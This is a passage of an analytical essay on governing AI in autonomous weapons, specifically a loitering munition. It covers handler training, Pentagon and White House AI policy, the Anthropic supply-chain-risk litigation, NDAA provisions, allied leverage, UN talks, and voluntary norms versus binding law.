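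Wood separates kinds of trust, following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. People may trust something's performance, believing it capable (it can do the task) or reliable (it does so consistently), or they may trust it morally, believing it sincere or ethical. A crew could rightly trust the munition to find and hit vehicles but have no reason to trust it to spare people nearby. Wood also argues that trust doesn't require transparency, since people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds.

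Handlers would join the weapon's development while engineers were still training the classifier. They would see the training data and the system's mistakes, and try to trick it themselves. In the field, they could refuse to launch if they judged the risk to civilians too high. Afterwards, they would help investigate failures and have some say over retraining. Because they would know the weapon and decide when to "take off the leash", Wood holds them responsible for what it does.

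This would give the operator much of what she lacked with the tractor. She would have been more suspicious if she had spent a week trying to fool the classifier with poles and tarpaulins. Wood also partly answers the objection that a munition, unlike a dog, destroys itself in its first successful attack, by suggesting that the handler could keep working with the same AI program as it moved between airframes.

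Wood raises several problems with his own proposal. Networked weapons can repeat one error across many platforms, whereas a dog's mistake usually affects only that dog. Handlers may also become too attached to machines that an army needs to be able to lose, and he cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. It is also unclear how an AI could be sincere. He presents the proposal as a sketch and leaves the practical details to later work with policymakers and soldiers.

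Scale is a harder problem, because one classifier may run on thousands of munitions and most crews can't take part in its training or have a say in each update. An army could send a few experienced handlers to work with the engineers and then teach the rest, but most crews would then know the weapon only from a course. Crews would also need regular feedback on what their munitions hit to inform the "gut feelings" that Wood wants them to rely on when time is short.

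Wood also wants handlers to view the AI as a collaborator, though he doesn't believe it is an agent. He hopes this will keep them alert to its unpredictability. Schwarz gives a reason to expect that it will make them less alert, since people already tend to attribute intentions and authority to machines whose workings they can't see. Trials could settle this by comparing how many planted errors crews catch after each kind of training.

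Finally, a handler who is responsible for everything the weapon does could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Wood's proposal is fair only if the handler's authority matches her responsibility. She would have to be free to refuse a launch without harming her career, and someone else would have to answer for errors she could not have foreseen from her training.

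## What holds voluntary commitments in place

Testing crews with planted errors, setting minimum checking times and letting handlers refuse a launch all slow an army down, cost it money or make it lose targets. A government that has only promised these measures can decide they are not worth these losses. Whether it keeps its word depends partly on who can withdraw the promise and what they would have to do first.

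| Form of the commitment | Who can withdraw it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration between states | Any government that endorsed it | Nothing formal |
| The Pentagon's five principles | Secretary of defense | A new memorandum |
| Presidential memorandum | President | A new memorandum |
| Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department | A new version, and an explanation to Congress's defence committees within 30 days |
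| Limits in a supplier's contract | Both sides by agreement, or the government by changing supplier | Negotiation, or a rival willing to sell |
| Act of Congress | Congress, normally with the president | Votes in both houses |
| Treaty | Any party to it, as a rule | Formal notice, often months ahead |

A duty to build governable AI would be much safer in a statute than in a memorandum, because repealing a statute takes public votes and gives opponents time to object.

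### Leadership

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes it as a six-page document, the third of its kind in four years, with seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Swarm Forge, is meant to find, test and scale up new ways of using AI in combat. Another would use AI agents in battle management, all the way to "kill chain execution".

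Hegseth kept the term Responsible AI but changed its meaning. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he used it to mean that the models the department buys should have no "ideological 'tuning'" and no usage limits stricter than the law. Neither requirement has much to do with whether a munition can distinguish lawful targets from protected ones, such as ambulances.

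According to Defense One, the strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI. But it did not repeal the five principles, and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 still required the AI in weapons to be consistent with them. A programme manager therefore had to follow both the current secretary's strategy and a directive issued before it.

The strategy's main argument is against delay. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes its slogan "speed wins" and its judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means roughly how closely a system does what people intend. The reasoning is that rivals are fielding military AI too, so an army that waits for a perfect system may face an enemy that already has a good one.

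The memorandum applies this ranking both to software that schedules truck repairs and to the loitering munition, in war and in peacetime. The ranking is sensible for the repair software, because mistakes do little harm and someone soon notices them. It is harder to defend for the munition, whose mistakes can kill and whose crew may never learn what it hit. The harm from delay also varies. Three more weeks of testing might lead to deaths in the middle of a war and do almost no harm in peacetime.

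According to a Defense One article, commanders may be unsure whether a long-standing preference for "meaningful human control" still applies. The Defense Department never adopted that phrase as its standard. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser rule that constrains a commander in a hurry less than the article suggests.

#### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

Five months later, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11, 2026) set policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It requires them to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each of these terms.

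Reliability has its usual engineering meaning. Robustness goes further than the Pentagon's principle of reliability because it includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". For example, a munition tested in summer would also have to work in snow. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives.

Controllability comes closest to governability, but it is weaker. It means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". If two of its munitions hit tractors, an army could meet that definition by grounding the rest and retraining the classifier. The definition does not require that a crew be able to stop a munition during its dive. The list omits explainability and traceability.

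The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly shows "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, agencies must end its contracts and its work as a subcontractor as far as the law allows. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

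Supporters of the memorandum can make a good case from its text. It calls for rigorous testing, gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods, and prioritizes research on reliability and controllability. Its limits on suppliers would protect a crew from losing its munitions mid-battle because a company objected to the war or an enemy had broken into the company's network.

The memorandum's wording supports its critics on speed and accountability. Gallego fears that officials will shorten testing because of the instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers". The memorandum makes commanders accountable, but for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy. It mentions civilians, such as the people living in the munition's search square, only in the introduction, where AI is to help "minimize harm to civilians".

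A later president could rescind NSPM-11, just as NSPM-11 rescinded the national security memorandum on AI that President Biden had signed less than 20 months earlier, in October 2024.

### Suppliers

A company that refuses to sell its AI for certain uses does not depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the Pentagon. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested the limits of such a refusal.

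Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Hegseth's January strategy, by contrast, gave the under secretary for research and engineering 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. By February the two sides were in open conflict. Anthropic wanted assurances on both uses, and the government refused to accept any restriction.

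No American law bans autonomous weapons in general, and the requirement for human judgment comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which is policy, not law. If the department weakened the directive, a supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" would have no contractual ground for objecting. OpenAI reportedly reached an agreement under which its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control was required. The department can remove that requirement if it comes from department policy.

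The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products it considers a security danger. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

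Because the rulings concern different laws, both could stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

The dispute shows that a supplier can make a limit public and difficult to override. It forced the government to argue in court about a policy that officials might otherwise have changed quietly. But Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere. NSPM-11 requires agencies to bring in advanced models "from multiple vendors", which protects them if a supplier fails and also reduces the leverage of any supplier that objects.

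A supplier may also be unable to see whether the customer respects its limits. The armed forces kept using Claude during the war on Iran. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike on the school in Minab. To check that a limit on use is being followed, a supplier needs a record like the munition's log, and it doesn't get one when its system runs on a classified network.

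Even when relying on companies works, it faces the serious objection that voters can remove a president but did not choose Anthropic's board. A different company might use the same power to impose conditions that few people want. The usual reply is that no firm has to sell and a buyer can refuse terms it dislikes. This reply is strong before the contract begins but weaker once troops depend on the software, the situation NSPM-11 addresses.

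The supplier is probably an even weaker check for the example munition. Anthropic has many other customers, but a small firm that makes target-recognition software may have only one, and refusing an order to lower the score threshold could put it out of business.

### Congress

Congress can make a rule that the department cannot withdraw. It usually does so through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which Basumallik and colleagues count among the few bills that must pass every year.

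So far, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report information. Under the act for the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon has 30 days to report each waiver of the senior review. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department need not report when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date. They would require an update in those cases and regular updates for waivers without an end date.

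The same act brings the ethical principles into law in a small way. It requires a team led by the CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, which must cover, among other things, compliance with ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven would easily meet that threshold, but a munition with 200 crews of two would have only 400 users.

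Passing a law doesn't ensure that anyone carries it out on time. The act also required the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had done so, although the act does not require the department to announce the committee.

#### The Senate draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further. According to the Arms Control Association, its draft for the 2027 fiscal year would require autonomous weapons to:

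- let human operators supervise them, and give those operators enough data to do so;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that returns manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

The draft also sets up the repository for failures and near misses, and makes the senior review a legal requirement rather than only a policy. For the munition, the duty to record target selection could matter most, because Directive 3000.09 contains no equally specific duty. A programme office would probably need the crash-proof recorder.

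The draft's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from a separate provision, which Senator Mark Kelly added to keep authority over lethal force with people (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft also repeats the older phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both phrases would leave someone to decide how much responsibility or judgment is enough.

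Most of the committee's text follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). Its list of duties is close to the Pentagon's five principles, including a means to "disengage or deactivate" weapons that misbehave. Where the department promised to reduce unintended bias, the bill calls for steps to ensure accuracy. The committee's wording differs in places, but the bill shows how much a law of this kind could change:

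| Question | Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| When is the first review? | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves? | Three senior officials, at both points | The under secretary for research and engineering, who consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding |
| How long does approval last? | Until a substantial change | Three years, shared with any "substantially similar variant" |
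| What do exempt weapons escape? | The senior review | The review, and the bill's general duties and tests |
| Can anyone waive the legal review? | No | The under secretary can temporarily waive the updated one before fielding, for a conflict or a "compelling national interest" |

Some of the bill's requirements are stricter than the directive's. The bill requires a review before prototyping, when engineers can still add a recorder cheaply, and its approvals expire, so officials have to review the system again. It also requires a monitoring regime before fielding. Three of the ten officials in the GAO survey could not confirm that their projects had one.

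Other parts are looser. One official would do work that now needs three, and that official supervises the office responsible for promoting AI. If each new software version counted as a similar variant, a single approval could cover 12 to 27 versions of the munition over three years, at four to nine versions a year. New versions would still need tests, but the under secretary would not have to verify the weapon again.

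The bill divides weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but defines the levels by how dangerous a failure would be. Its review rules don't require more human involvement at the higher level. The loitering munition would clearly be at Level 2, but its designers would still not know whether four seconds is enough.

The bill is also unclear about decision-support software. It applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, so it seems to cover the classifier at headquarters that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But it later exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a lawyer could argue that this exemption includes the classifier.

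One exception deals directly with jamming. It would exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the secretary had reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. This review would force the department to make the right comparison, between the munition and a remotely piloted drone. The secretary would have to notify the defence committees, and any one of them could object within 30 days. But the committee veto may not last, because presidents have treated such vetoes as unconstitutional since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983.

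Some critics wanted the draft to go further. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the moves in Congress but saw important gaps in the protection of civilians. Senator Adam Schiff proposed separate design and safety rules in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). His rules would also cover semi-autonomous weapons. The committee's text bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out the ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on AI choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

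#### The final bill

The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that this is more detailed than NSPM-11 but leaves the department far more discretion than the Senate draft does. The Senate draft does not address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether they could continue.

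On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that combines the two chambers' bills. It is still uncertain whether this text includes the Senate's framework. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contain only narrower items, such as autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, a test and evaluation repository, and a section on the deputy directors of the operational test office. But the framework would amend acquisition law, which these two titles do not cover as a whole, so its absence from them does not show that negotiators dropped it.

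Even under a strong statute, Congress would depend on the department for facts. A court is unlikely to hear a complaint from someone living in the area a weapon searches, and much of the evidence would be secret. In practice, Congress enforces such rules by holding hearings and withholding money, which works only if some members keep following the issue.

### Allies

Allied armies fight together, so each has a practical interest in how the others' weapons behave. Suppose a British battalion holds part of the front next to an American unit whose munitions keep searching for targets after the enemy jams their link. The British commander could demand that munitions flying over her sector return when jammed, or refuse to let them in. Host governments have similar leverage over bases, as Gallego warned.

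This pressure can also weaken a standard. If an ally's own munitions turn back under jamming while American ones hit their targets, its generals may ask for the American setting. Allies that buy American weapons also get American software, and are in a poor position to insist on a different design. Some of that dependence may be declining. Defense One observed in January that many European allies were turning away from US technology companies. Those allies would be freer to set their own standards but would have less say over American ones.

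A shared certification standard, like the one NATO's review board set out to develop, would give allies more leverage than persuasion alone. A supplier that wanted to sell in a dozen countries would build to the standard even if its own government had lost interest. But the countries requiring it must make up a large enough market to matter to the supplier, and the United States can always offer a large market without requiring it.

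### The United Nations talks

A treaty would turn a state's voluntary commitment into a legal obligation to other states. Governments have discussed one on autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts has handled the subject since 2016. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

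By March 2026 more than 70 states reportedly supported moving to negotiations on the chair's draft. The draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, a description the example munition would fit. Delegates disagreed most about the human role. The United States opposed the term "human control" and reportedly offered "good faith human judgment and care", which other delegations thought too weak. Good faith describes the operator's state of mind, so the woman who let the munition hit the tractor would have satisfied it.

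In September the experts agreed on a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", wording that let both supporters and opponents of a treaty accept it. The full conference followed on 21 November. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments gave experts two years to draw up international rules and left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

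The decision is still a change, since the earlier mandates covered only elements of a possible instrument. But the text may not be ready until late 2028, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The need for consensus could also lead to wording as open to interpretation as "appropriate".

### Voluntary norms or binding law

The best argument for voluntary norms is that states can agree on them quickly. The Political Declaration had 47 endorsers nine months after the United States unveiled it, while the UN talks took 13 years to reach the drafting stage. Military AI changed so much in that time that a treaty finished in 2016 might have had no useful rules for language models that write target files.

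Voluntary norms can also cover more than the UN draft, which deals only with weapons. Governments that would never accept international limits on their headquarters software have endorsed principles that apply to it. And a department can revise its guidance when a new kind of failure appears. Basumallik and colleagues warn that detailed legislation may become too rigid or go out of date.

Governments can endorse a declaration quickly partly because doing so commits them to little. Dozens of signatures don't ensure that any munition has a working abort function, as the GAO study of ten projects suggests. Voluntary commitments are also least dependable when keeping them would put a government at the greatest disadvantage. In the earlier example, an army whose munitions returned whenever an enemy jammed them needed two and a half times as many munitions. A government might accept that in peacetime,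 or if it trusted its rivals to do the same. In a war it is losing, it has strong reason to change the setting, and having endorsed a declaration won't prevent it from doing so.

Binding law makes it harder to change course, but not impossible. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they fear a Russian attack. They had to give six months' notice and explain their reasons, and the treaty would have kept them bound if they had been at war when the six months ended. A government doesn't have to give any notice before dropping a voluntary principle.

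Verification is a more serious problem for binding rules on autonomy. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from outside whether a munition needs human approval to strike, and its owner could change that with a software update the next day. Experts could not establish how the Kargu-2 had worked in Libya even after a UN investigation. A state that doubts its rival's compliance may cheat first, and a treaty that only careful states obey would leave them worse off.

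That favours rules about things outsiders can observe. A munition's fuel limits how long it can fly, and a wreck shows whether it carried a receiver for abort orders, as the Molniya wreckage did. Limits on duration, like those Bode and Watts propose, would therefore be easier to check than a general duty of human control. Target records would help investigators after a strike if the state gave them access.

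A government can also split the requirements between statute and department guidance. The statute could require testing the crew with the weapon, keeping records and reporting waivers, while the guidance sets the number of trials and the details of the display. If Congress fears that its rules will become outdated, it can give them an end date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest one to two years, which would require legislators to review the evidence again. The rules could also lapse if Congress could not agree to renew them.
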